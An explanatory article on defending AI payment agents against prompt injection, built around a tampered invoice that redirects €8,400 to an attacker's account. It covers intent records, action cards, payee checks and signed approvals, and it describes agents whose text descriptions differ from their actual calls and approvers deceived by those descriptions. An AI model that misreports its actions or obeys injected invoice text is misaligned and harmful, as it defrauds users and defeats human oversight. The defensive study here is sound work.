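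A complete echo states every detail that would make the payment wrong if it were incorrect, and marks the ones the agent filled in. After the clerk has chosen the brochures, it could read: "Pay Harlow Print €8,400 for the brochures. Not stated by you: the account, ending 4471, from the supplier register; the date, today. The €4,800 catalogue invoice stays unpaid." The last sentence matters because people find it hard to notice omissions. Without it, a clerk who wanted both invoices paid could easily approve the €8,400 without realizing that the catalogue invoice was left out.

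An echo should not include every detail. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) recount studies from the 1990s in which pilots made more mistakes repeating controllers' instructions as the messages became more complex. An echo that also lists the paying bank's address and the agent's reasoning would make it harder for the clerk to find the two or three values that need checking.

### What repeating back catches

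Hospitals and air traffic control have long used the same routine, called read-back. The recipient repeats the message, and the sender checks the repetition. *Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), stresses that the recipient must acknowledge the message and the sender must then confirm that the recipient has understood it. When an agent echoes an instruction, the agent is the recipient and the clerk is the sender.

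The clearest numbers come from laboratories that telephone urgent test results to hospital staff. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) covers 822 calls at three healthcare organisations in which the recipients were asked to repeat what they had heard. The laboratories caught and corrected 29 errors, a rate of 3.5%. Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with six errors in 95 calls. Asking for the repetition and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error caught. The study counted only the errors that read-back exposed, not those it missed.

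A study of air traffic control gives an idea of how often errors go uncorrected when instructions are repeated back. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) coded ten hours of radio traffic from the Kansas City control centre. Controllers issued 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots repeated nine of them wrongly, a rate of 0.77%, compared with 0.76% in a 1993 study. The controllers corrected seven of the nine errors and missed two. With so few errors, the true share that controllers miss could be anywhere from about 6% to 55%. Pilots also asked controllers to repeat themselves 28 times, about three times as often as they repeated something wrongly. An agent would also do well to ask when it is unsure.

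Eight of the nine errors involved radio frequencies, which are strings of digits like account numbers. But the controllers had spoken the frequency seconds earlier and knew what they should hear. A clerk who typed "pay Harlow Print what we owe them" never mentioned an account, and may not know whether Harlow Print's ends in 4471 or 9032. Read-back should therefore work well for the parts of an order that the user has in mind, such as which invoices to pay, and much less well for values that the agent looked up.

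*Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) extended the evidence to simulated medical emergencies. Both parties are people in all these settings. An agent can restate an instruction perfectly and still do something else, which is much less of a worry with a pilot.

### How well people review an agent's plan

Experiments with AI agents are less encouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise each step, do both or do neither. The plans were faulty for the three riskier tasks (a currency exchange, a credit card repayment and a repair booking) and correct for the other three.

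For each plan, participants stated whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome. In each group, 79% to 89% trusted the faulty plan for the card repayment, though the agent often completed the repayment correctly anyway. The currency task is stronger evidence of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Of the participants who could not edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, but none of them got the right result. Participants who could edit it got the right result in 10% to 13% of cases.

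Editing also made a correct plan less likely to succeed. With no human involvement, the agent's plan for setting some alarms worked 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan before the agent ran it alone, the success rate fell to 75%. Taking part in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model, so we can learn little about current agents from its errors. The finding that participants readily trusted plausible plans is probably less outdated.

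These results support asking the user a question over showing a filled-in guess. Suppose an agent guesses the wrong invoices 20% of the time, and users notice 20% of the wrong guesses, near the top of what He and colleagues observed for the card repayment. The agent then makes the wrong payment in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases, even though the user reviews every one. A question that offers both readings of the instruction gives the user no default to approve without checking.

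Interfaces that point out assumptions have had mixed results. In the last of three studies, each with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) tested a display for a web-browsing agent that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This is close to an echo with its inferred values marked. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than users of the ordinary display were.

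*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that made people do some of the thinking themselves. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. Some participants had to name an assumption behind a step of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step failed, some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The participants who named assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against the control group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the raw ranking reversed, and naming assumptions went with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt. Adding such a prompt to a firm's payment screen is unlikely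 to help much.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed a defect, and many of their checks were too general to reveal it.

Plan review seems to do worse than read-back mainly because it is harder. The laboratory worker checks one short message against a result they have just read out, while the reviewer of a plan has to work out what a correct plan would look like and then find where several paragraphs of plausible text differ from it. An echo should therefore resemble the telephone call as far as possible, with a few fields, in the user's terms, about choices the user has already made, and code can check the rest.

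### Fixing the record before the agent reads the invoice

Code can only do so if the record is independent of whatever misled the agent. In the earlier example of the tampered invoice, a pale line gives 9032 as Harlow Print's new account. Once the clerk has chosen the brochures, the program could store the record before the agent opens the PDF, or the agent could open the PDF first and write the record afterwards.

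| Field | Record stored before the PDF is open | Record written after the PDF is open | Payment call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Harlow Print | Harlow Print | Harlow Print |
| Account | Ending 4471 | Ending 9032 | Ending 9032 |
| Amount | €8,400 | €8,400 | €8,400 |
| Result of comparing it with the call | The account differs, so the gate holds the payment | Every field matches | |

The late record is worse than none. The agent would echo "Harlow Print, €8,400, account ending 9032", and a clerk who doesn't know the account by heart would agree. The firm would then have a record of the clerk approving an instruction that the attacker wrote. Checking the firm's supplier register would still catch this payment, but a consumer paying a plumber for the first time has no register to check.

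The order of events that follows from this is short.

1. A program builds the record from the user's words and trusted sources only.
2. The agent or the program echoes the record, and the user corrects it.
3. The gate stores the corrected record where the agent can't change it.
4. The agent reads the invoice and prepares the payment.
5. The gate compares the call with the record, field by field, and holds any call that differs.

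If the clerk writes "pay the brochure invoice when it comes", the amount isn't known yet. The record can fix the payee and the account and set an upper limit on the amount, say €9,000 from the printer's quote. When the invoice arrives, the clerk needs to confirm only the amount, which is marked as coming from the supplier.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) checks each call an agent makes against a list of the calls the task should need. A separate planner writes the list from the user's instruction and the available tools, without seeing any outside material. Gong and Deng tested this on 1,054 attack cases and, to make the test hard, told the agent to obey any command it came across. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it.

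Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often over trivial differences such as "last_week" against "lastweek". Gong and Deng therefore had a language model judge the mismatches, which cut wrongful blocks to 1.49% overall. The check then depends on a model's judgement again, and this model also reads the agent's stated reasons, which injected text may have shaped. Payments mostly don't need this model, because code can reduce "8,400.00" and "€8400" to the same number and compare account numbers exactly.

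A record of intent also catches errors that checks on a value's source miss. Suppose the register also lists a supplier called Harlow Paints, and the agent picks it instead of Harlow Print. The account comes from the firm's own trusted register, so a rule that blocks only values from untrusted content would not stop the payment. Ameur and colleagues built 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material. A defence that checked only sources let all 50 through, and IntentFlow stopped them all. A stricter defence, modelled on CaMeL, also stopped all 50, but it required every value to appear word for word in the request and so rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. Under that rule, "pay Harlow Print" would fail because the clerk had not typed the account number.

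In IntentFlow's main test of 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded against source checks alone and 12.0% against the full system, which blocked none of the 200 matching legitimate tasks. The benchmark provided the correct intent for each task and marked which documents contained injections. When Ameur and colleagues had a live model extract the intent instead, none of 400 decisions changed, but they attribute this to the benchmark, which doesn't make extraction difficult. How often a real system would record a real clerk's instruction incorrectly remains unknown. Echoing the instruction back is meant to catch this error, because checking a payment against a wrong record will approve the wrong payment.

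Users may also welcome earlier checks for practical reasons. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes, once with a single check at the end and once with checks along the way. They finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. In earlier interviews, a participant whose result was far from what they wanted said that if the agent had stopped sooner, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were". The participants could redo the task, which a clerk often can't do with a transfer.

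### When the echo is right and the payment is wrong

The model produces the echo as text and the payment as a separate tool call, and nothing in the model guarantees that they match. An agent that has accepted 9032 as the new account may still tell the clerk "account ending 4471", because the conversation so far suggests it or because the injected text told the agent to hide the change. The clerk would see the expected account and approve the payment, and the money would go to 9032.

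This gap doesn't require an attacker. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of tasks that went wrong after they gave them to agents. In 13.0% of the reports, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In another 11.5%, it left the expected course, for example by departing from a plan the user had already accepted. Similarly, a pilot can repeat a frequency correctly and then misdial it. Lennertz and colleagues mention earlier work that lists misdialling among the reasons pilots end up on the wrong frequency.

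Reports that an agent writes after acting are no safer. In the first of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked an agent to put food from a pizza restaurant into an online basket. The participant read the agent's log, which listed three added items, and believed it, but the basket contained two.

The user's agreement to an echo should therefore settle what the record contains but never release money by itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related point that approval is most useful when a person can compare a concrete proposal with the original intent. For the clerk, that proposal is the pending call, shown on a display that the gate builds from the call's own fields.

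Comparing a call with the record can also miss changes to free text. All 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow in the main test had altered the subject of an email, the description of an event or the contents of a file. All 134 attacks on the fields that decide whom or what a call reaches failed. Free text is a small part of the risk in a bank transfer, where the account and amount determine where the money goes and how much is sent, but it is nearly all of the risk in a contract. Even if the record fixes the counterparty, price and signing date, the agent can still send the right company a document with a different liability clause.

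## Showing the action itself and not the agent's description

An agent's echo may not match its payment call, so the clerk needs a display built from the call itself. Because the gate holds the call, it can build this display, called an action card, using ordinary code and no wording from the agent.

### What you see is what you sign

Engineers working on digital signatures faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A digital signature is calculated from the bits of a document. Nobody can do this by hand, so a computer both displays the document and signs it, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it signed the document it displayed. In 1998 the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the missing guarantee "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that signing on an ordinary computer is untrustworthy in principle,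 because it is extremely difficult to verify that nobody has tampered with it.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object to the phrase "what you see is what you sign" because a signer never sees the bits, only one of the ways a computer could turn them into words and images. The display and the signing device must therefore receive the same bits, which a careful design can ensure. What the display shows must also mean the same to the signer as it later will to the recipient. If F_S is the signer's display and F_V the recipient's, the requirement is F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc), where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The two displays need not look alike. For example, a faxed order is still valid if the recipient's copy is blurrier than the original, as long as it is complete and unambiguous.

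For a payment, the document is the tool call, F_S is the card, and F_V is the bank's reading of the call. Suppose the call gives the amount as "8.400". A card that treats the full stop as a decimal point shows €8.40, while a bank that follows the German convention and treats it as a thousands separator pays €8,400. The clerk has then approved a different payment from the one the bank makes, even though nobody tampered with anything.

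Banks faced a harder version of this problem when malicious software on a customer's PC became able to change both a transfer and the web page that displayed it. Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory responded with a USB device the size of a memory stick, with its own small display and two buttons. The customer uses the bank's website as usual, but all the traffic passes through the device. When it recognises a transfer, it stops the traffic, displays the important details and continues only if the customer presses OK. The encrypted connection to the bank ends inside the device, so software on the PC can't change what the display shows. Baentsch and colleagues describe the device as a window to the bank's server. An action card similarly needs to show details that come from the gate and that the agent can't change.

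European law includes this principle in two places. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the payment rules, requires banks to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. *Requirements for qualified electronic signature creation devices* forbids these devices from altering the data to be signed or preventing the signatory from seeing it before signing.

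A display outside the attacker's control can still fail if people can't understand it. Cryptocurrency wallets ask users to approve each transaction before signing it, but most mainstream ones show little more than a token symbol, an address or an amount. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), users often see only fragments of what their signature authorises.

### Three displays of one payment

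Suppose the agent has read the tampered invoice, and the call waiting at the gate would pay Harlow Print €8,400 to the account ending 9032. The clerk could see this payment in three ways.

The simplest confirmation is a question in the agent's chat: "I'm ready to pay Harlow Print's brochure invoice of €8,400. Shall I go ahead?" The clerk could notice a wrong supplier or amount if the agent reports them correctly, but the question doesn't include the account. If the clerk asks for it, the same agent answers, and it may well say 4471.

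The agent could instead send a request to the clerk's phone: "Payment approval. Harlow Print, €8,400.00, account ending 4471. Approve or deny?" This resembles a bank's own confirmation and contains more detail. The agent may well have no control over the phone, but it wrote the text. A careful clerk would look up Harlow Print in the supplier register, find 4471 there and approve. This message is arguably more dangerous than the chat question, because checking it gives the clerk false reassurance.

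The gate's action card could look like this.

| Line on the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay "Harlow Print" 8,400.00 EUR |
| To account | The full number, ending 9032 |
| Warning | The firm has never paid this account |
| Warning | The supplier register lists an account ending 4471 for "Harlow Print" |
| Your instruction | "pay Harlow Print what we owe them"; you chose the brochures only |
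| Agent's explanation (unverified) | Folded away until the clerk opens it |

Here the clerk doesn't need to have memorized either number to notice that the money would go to an unfamiliar account. The first two lines come from the fields of the call, and code produces the warnings by comparing those fields with the register and past payments.

*The Verifiable Action Card* expresses the difference in two formulas. Let θ(a) be the real details of an action a, such as what it does, for whom and for how much, and let I be the user's instruction. An ordinary confirmation in a web browser shows a description σ = f(ℓ, m), where ℓ is a label from the web page and m is text from the model. An attacker can influence both ℓ and m, and σ doesn't depend on θ(a), so the description can still look harmless when the action changes. The card uses σ = g(θ(a), I), so an attacker can change the description only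 by changing the action, and the card then shows that change.

A firm that wants its approval gate to show the action itself will probably have to build that display. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten software kits for building agents. The kits that pass structured tool calls to an approver leave the display to the developer. Only one, OpenClaw, came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the displayed text.

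### Rules for building the card

Two different calls should never produce the same card. If they do, a person who approves one call may be approving the other. A card that shows only the last four digits of an account number breaks this rule, since about one account in 10,000 ends in 9032. A real card has to print the whole number. Kodathala and colleagues run an automated test for this on the cards their own gate produces. Their card also follows most of the rules below, and the other rules come from other researchers' designs.

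- **Quote each value and state its type.** Quotation marks show where a name begins and ends, and a type distinguishes the word "true" from a setting that is switched on. The gate should convert an amount into a number and a currency before it draws the card, and then pay that same number.
- **List every recipient in the title.** A bank transfer usually has one, but an email may have several, and a recipient in a field the reader skips will receive the message all the same.
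- **Make invisible characters visible.** Some characters take up no ink, and others change the order in which a line appears. The gate should print a marker in place of each and add a warning. For account numbers, it can simply refuse anything except the expected letters and digits. The signing method of Josang and Alfayyadh applied directly only to plain text without accents, which would be too strict for a supplier called Müller.
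- **Mark long values.** The card cuts them at a fixed length, warns that there is more and lets the reader open the rest.
- **Keep the agent out of the labels.** Headings such as "Payee" come from the gate. If the agent chose the name of a field, the card prints that name in a separate part, where nobody can mistake it for one of the gate's own headings.
- **Flag what is new or unrequested.** A first payment to an account gets a warning, and so does any value that differs from the intent record. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, add that the card should quote the user's own instruction, so that nobody has to judge the action from memory.
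- **Set the agent's explanation apart.** It belongs in a folded box with a label stating that the agent wrote it and that it may be false.
- **Make refusal the easy choice.** In *The Verifiable Action Card*, "Deny" is the most prominent button and the one selected by default.

No language model should write any part of the card. A model's summary would read more smoothly, but hostile text in the call could influence it, and the clerk would again be approving a description.

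When an agent works through a web browser, its tool call may contain only "click on element 12", so a card showing the exact call wouldn't tell the approver what the click would do. The software behind *The Verifiable Action Card* therefore reads the form that the click would submit, including fields that the page doesn't display, and takes the recipient, amount and destination from there. The paper compares this card with no confirmation in 24 test scenarios. Without the card, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, none succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The approvers were simulations that read the card attentively, so the result shows that the card contained the right evidence, but not how often a hurried person would use it.

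### What approvers catch from the card

Kodathala and colleagues compared a description written by the agent with a card written by the gate. In their simplest example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a second recipient but omits them from its otherwise accurate description. The researchers showed both versions to 15 current language models acting as approvers, a job that some deployed agents already give to a model. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. One model justified its approval by writing that "the action matches the user's request exactly", which was true of the description it was shown.

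A larger experiment used 609 attack cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. In each case, the agent described the step the user wanted but requested the attacker's step. The approver was a program that compared everything on the display with the task. Attacks succeeded in 54% of cases when the display showed the agent's text and in 3% when it showed the card. In the banking tasks, the rate fell from 67% to zero. The attacks that still succeeded with the card used actions that the gate's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

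The researchers acknowledge that this approver is more thorough than any person, so the 3% is a best case. They also simulated an approver that believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. The card did not help that approver, and attacks still succeeded 54% of the time. When the researchers removed the explanation from the card, the rate dropped to 5%. Labeling the explanation as unverified helps only readers who act on the label. For a payment, the card can leave out the explanation, because the clerk needs the payee, the account and the amount, not the agent's reasons.

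Leaving fields off the card also lets more attacks through. The researchers chose how often a third simulated approver overlooked differences, such as one time in five for a small change to an email address. Even though the agent described its actions honestly, this approver let through 20% of attacks when the display contained only a payee and an amount, compared with 6% with the full card. The short display left out the subject and body of emails and any additional recipients.

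The 15 language models also judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests several times each, for a total of 6,120 decisions. They caught 30% of the attacks when judging from the agent's description, with individual models between 13% and 52%. They caught 98% when judging from the card, and every model caught at least 90%. Their detection rate on the card was lowest, at 88%, for attacks that replaced a value with a plausible one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The card shows the new value, but it looks normal unless the reader compares it digit by digit. Code should make that comparison and print the result.

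The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the agent's text. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The researchers had filled email bodies and uploads with stand-in text to keep real content out of the experiment, and the card displayed this text while the agent's description did not. Of 103 wrongful refusals, 88 cited the stand-in text, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, because the models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that cited the stand-in text were counted as a miss. Still, a card that shows more gives an approver more to object to, and a firm should expect some questions about invoice references that are merely unfamiliar.

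No human subjects took part in any of these experiments, so they can't show how often a clerk would catch a false account.

### What people catch

Hossain and colleagues tested people on a harder problem. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media, assigned 20 to each of four displays, and asked each person to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

| What the display contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
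|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around one sentence about the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More than four in ten unsafe requests got through even when people saw the exact call, partly because the call looked acceptable in two-thirds of the unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has filled with raw invoice rows. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so a card that lists the tool, the recipient and the file shows nothing wrong. To spot the problem, the reviewer has to know what the user had forbidden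 and what the file contains.

The display in the last row quotes the user's instruction, lists the file's recorded history and shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, without calling this a violation. People who used it approved fewer unsafe requests and decided faster than those who had the same facts in a log. After adjustment, their rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so arranging the facts this way may have made no difference. The gap between the first and last rows is large enough to take seriously, even with only 20 people per display.

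A redirected payment is an easier case, because the false account appears in the request itself. Even so, people using the fullest display approved 7 of the 40 unsafe requests where the problem was visible in this way. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers presumably soon learned to look for trouble, whereas a clerk who sees one false account a year has much less reason to look.

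Software did better with the same evidence. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block requests on its own, one agent carried out 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Without the user's own restriction, the monitor detected 38% of violations spread over several steps, down from 86%. For a payment card, these results are a reason to have the gate compare the call with the intent record and print each difference as a warning, as in the Harlow Print card, instead of showing the two side by side for the clerk to compare.

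*Are You Sure?* (2026) studied 303 people who faced deception through an agent and found that susceptibility was widespread. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. The clerk can check a line that reads "The firm has never paid this account" in a second, but deciding what to do next is harder.

### Whose account is it?

An action card can be accurate and still not show who owns the account ending 9032. The IBM device had the same limit. The bank's server had the account number shown on the display, but the display couldn't show whether the customer had the right one. The supplier register can confirm who owns a known account, but it can't do this for a new supplier or for an existing supplier that really has changed banks.

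The payee's bank knows who holds the account, and in the euro area it must now help the payer's bank confirm the name. Since 9 October 2025, Article 5c of the EU's rules on euro transfers (available on EUR-Lex) has required the payer's bank in the euro area to check the payee's name against the account number before it lets the payer authorise the transfer. The check is free. Banks in EU countries outside the euro have until July 2027 to comply.

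The payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank, which gives one of four answers. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists them, and each calls for a different response from a gate.

| Answer | What a gate could do |
|---|---|
| Match | Print the result on the card and keep every other check in force |
| Close match, with the name on the account | Print both names and hold the payment |
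| No match | Hold the payment until someone has called the supplier |
| Verification not possible | Treat the account as unchecked, never as a match |

The tampered invoice directs the money to an account that Harlow Print doesn't hold. The bank holding that account compares "Harlow Print" with the real holder's name and replies that they don't match. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, describes this as a fraud the check can stop, in which the payer knows the payee's name but someone has replaced the account number. The central bank's service handled 57.4 million checks between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. In a survey that February, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed such checks when making a transfer, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. These reports don't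 separate fraud from typing errors, but both send money to the wrong account.

For the check, the gate should send the name from the intent record and the account from the call. If the agent takes both from the invoice, a match shows only that whoever wrote the invoice knows who holds the account.

Even with the right procedure, a match confirms only that the named supplier holds the account, because the bank can't know which supplier the firm owes. If the agent confuses Harlow Print with Harlow Paints and the check is run on Harlow Paints' name and account, the bank will report a match, since Harlow Paints does hold that account.

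False alarms are also likely. *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025), from the Euro Banking Association, an industry body, lists name matching and data quality as practical problems. Harlow Print might be the trading name of a company whose account is registered under another name. The law accepts either the commercial or the legal name, but the payee's bank can compare only with what it has on file. A firm can reduce repeated alarms by storing the account holder's exact name in its register once it has confirmed the account.

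The law requires a bank to warn the payer about a mismatch but does not let it use the check to stop the payer from authorising the transfer. A gate can be stricter and block a payment after "no match". Businesses that submit many payments as a package, as a firm with 400 payments a month might well do, may opt out of the check. A firm that lets an agent prepare such a package should keep the check on, because the package may contain a false account that nobody at the firm has seen.

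### Calling a number the firm already has

If the name check fails or a known supplier's account has changed, the clerk can ask Harlow Print to confirm the account number. A phone call works if it reaches the real supplier and the supplier, not the clerk, states the number.

1. The clerk takes the phone number from the supplier register or an old contract, never from the invoice, the email that came with it or the agent.
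2. The clerk calls that number. If someone has called the firm to announce the change, the clerk ends that call and dials the stored number.
3. The clerk asks Harlow Print to read out the account for payments and compares the answer with the full number on the card.
4. If the numbers differ, the clerk refuses the payment and tells Harlow Print that someone has altered its invoice. If they agree, the clerk approves the payment and, separately, the change to the register.

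Reading out 9032 to Harlow Print and asking whether it is correct would be quicker, but a busy person there might say yes without checking. Harlow Print has to say the number first, because only it knows the right one.

The agent should not make the call, even if it can speak on the phone. Its report that "Harlow Print confirmed the new account" would be another description written by the agent, which the gate could not check.

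Calls take more time than any other check described so far, so they suit only the payments that need them. The firm with 400 payments a month had 26 to new payees or changed accounts. Calling about all 26, at five minutes each, would take a little over two hours a month. Calling about only the six changed accounts would take half an hour and would still cover the kind of change in the tampered invoice, which listed a new account for a known supplier.

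New payees are harder to verify, because the firm may have no older number to call. A customer paying a plumber for the first time can ask for the account details in person. A firm that found its new supplier online has only the number on the supplier's website, and calling it confirms only that the account belongs to whoever answers. The firm has to find out who that is before it places an order, because a fake supplier can pass both the call and the name check when the payment comes up for approval.

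## Tying an approval to one exact action

Binding ties an approval to one exact action, so that any change to the action makes the approval invalid. Suppose the clerk has phoned Harlow Print, confirmed the account ending 4471 and pressed "Approve" on a card that shows €8,400 to that account. Before any money moves, the gate still has to match the approval to one of the agent's tool calls. In the meantime, the agent may send another call, change a field or repeat an old request. With binding, only the payment shown on the card can reach the bank.

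### What a "yes" can refer to

The clerk has one payment in mind when they tap the button, but software can record the tap at several levels of detail.

| What the approval names | What it also lets through |
|---|---|
| The agent's session | Every call until the session ends |
| The task, "pay the brochure invoice" | Any payment that the agent presents as part of the task |
| The tool, "send payment" | One payment of any amount to anyone |
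| The payee's name and the amount | €8,400 to any account, if the call labels it "Harlow Print" |
| Every field of the call | Nothing else |

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses two versions of an email assistant to work out how the difference between the third and last rows affects security. In each turn, the assistant reads an email, receives a reply that its user, Alice, has approved, and sends it. Its memory holds private data that none of her replies should contain.

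In the version with tool approval, Alice's "yes" permits the next use of the send tool, whatever the message contains. An email contains an injected instruction to send the private data, and the model follows it after Alice approves her reply but before the reply is sent. The software that checks calls finds an unused approval and lets the message through. Alice's reply then fails because the injected call has used up her approval. If the same thing happened to a payment, €8,400 would go to a stranger and the software would refuse the real payment to Harlow Print. The clerk might well mistake the refusal for a glitch and approve the payment again.

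In the version with call approval, Alice approves the exact text of the reply. An injected call passes only if it is identical to what she approved, in which case it does what she wanted. Dongol proves that every approved reply is eventually sent and nothing else is, whatever message the injection asks for, as long as the model does not keep obeying injections forever.

The proof compares the assistant with a reference version whose model never obeys text from outside. The assistant counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the reference version. This standard allows disclosures that Alice intends, such as the replies themselves, but not those that only an injection could cause.

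Call approval meets the standard against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages they receive, but fails it against one who also sees when each step happens. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected call succeeds and the reply goes out one step earlier than usual, so the attacker can tell from the timing whether the two are equal. That is very little information, and a gate that released approved payments at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes, would probably hide most of the difference. Dongol also shows that some otherwise secure designs leak information once an attacker can see which calls the software refuses. A payment gate should therefore report refusals to the clerk and its own log, and keep them off any page or message that an outsider can read.

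The proof assistant Isabelle checked all of these results, but the model behind them is too narrow to describe a typical payment agent. It covers only plan-then-execute agents, which fix their steps before they read untrusted content, whereas the agent that paid the tampered invoice chose each step as it went. It also covers data leaks but not hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without revealing data, such as sending Harlow Print's money to 9032. The email assistant is therefore good evidence that approving a tool is too loose, but a firm needs a different proof that exact approval keeps its money from going to the wrong account.

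### From a call to a signature

Kodathala and colleagues built a gate around their action card, which appeared in the experiments on displays. The gate handles a payment approval in six steps.

1. It writes the call in a standard form, with an expiry time, and stores it.
2. It computes a digest of the stored call, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. It combines the digest with an identifier for this approval and a one-time number.
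4. The user's phone shows the card and, if the user approves, signs the combination with a key that the agent does not have.
5. The gate checks the signature and the expiry time, marks the approval as used, and executes the call it stored in step 1.
6. If the agent has meanwhile sent the call again with any field changed, the gate refuses it and nothing runs.

Let a be the call, S(a) its standard form and H the digest function. The gate calculates h = H(S(a)) and then c = H(h, id, n), where id identifies the approval and n is the one-time number. The phone signs c. The signature is not valid for any other call, because a different call has a different h and therefore a different c.

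A standard form matters because the same payment can be written in many ways, such as "€8,400" and "8400.00 EUR". If the gate took digests of the raw text, an honest agent that wrote the same payment differently the second time would fail the check. It would be worse if two different payments had the same standard form. Kodathala and colleagues guard against that with a closed list of fields for each tool. Their gate refuses any field not on the list and allows at most one amount and one currency per call.

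Numbers need particular care because programming languages can write them differently. A Microsoft toolkit for governing agents binds approvals in much the same way, but it writes decimals in Python's format. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimals would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. The checker would then refuse a genuine payment, which is inconvenient, but it would not accept a false one. Storing amounts in whole cents, such as 840,000 for €8,400, avoids the problem.

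The gate computes digests with SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into 256 bits. Changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different digest. Finding two calls with the same digest would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make, so signing the digest is as good as signing the call.

The one-time number stops an approval from being used twice. Harlow Print may be owed €8,400 twice in one week, for two print runs. The two payments could match in every other field, so without the one-time number a single signature would be valid for both. The gate also has to mark the approval as used before it pays. If it paid first, two copies of the request that arrived together could both pass the check and be paid. But if the connection to the bank drops after the approval is marked as used, the gate may not know whether the payment went through.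 It should then check with the bank, and request a new approval from the clerk only if the payment did not go through.

The expiry time limits how long an old approval can cause harm. A firm can set one limit for the clerk to respond and another for the approved call to run. The card may have to wait overnight for the clerk, but once the clerk taps to approve, the gate has everything it needs, so the call should lapse if it hasn't run within a few minutes.

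For the signature, Kodathala and colleagues use a passkey, a private key that the phone applies only after its owner has unlocked it, for example with a fingerprint. The gate has only the matching public key, so it can check approvals but can't create them. These steps add little delay, as the gate took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call and 3.4 to verify an approval, not counting the network or the clerk's reading time.

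### An account that changes after the approval

Suppose the clerk approves the payment to 4471, and the agent then opens the tampered PDF for the first time, perhaps to copy the invoice reference. It reads the pale line and sends the payment call again with the account ending 9032.

| Event | If the approval names the tool | If the approval names the exact call |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk approves €8,400 to 4471 | The gate records a "yes" for "send payment" | The gate keeps the clerk's signature next to the stored call |
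| The agent sends the call with 9032 | The gate finds an unused approval | The gate computes a digest that differs from the signed one |
| Result | The thief receives €8,400 | The gate refuses the call |

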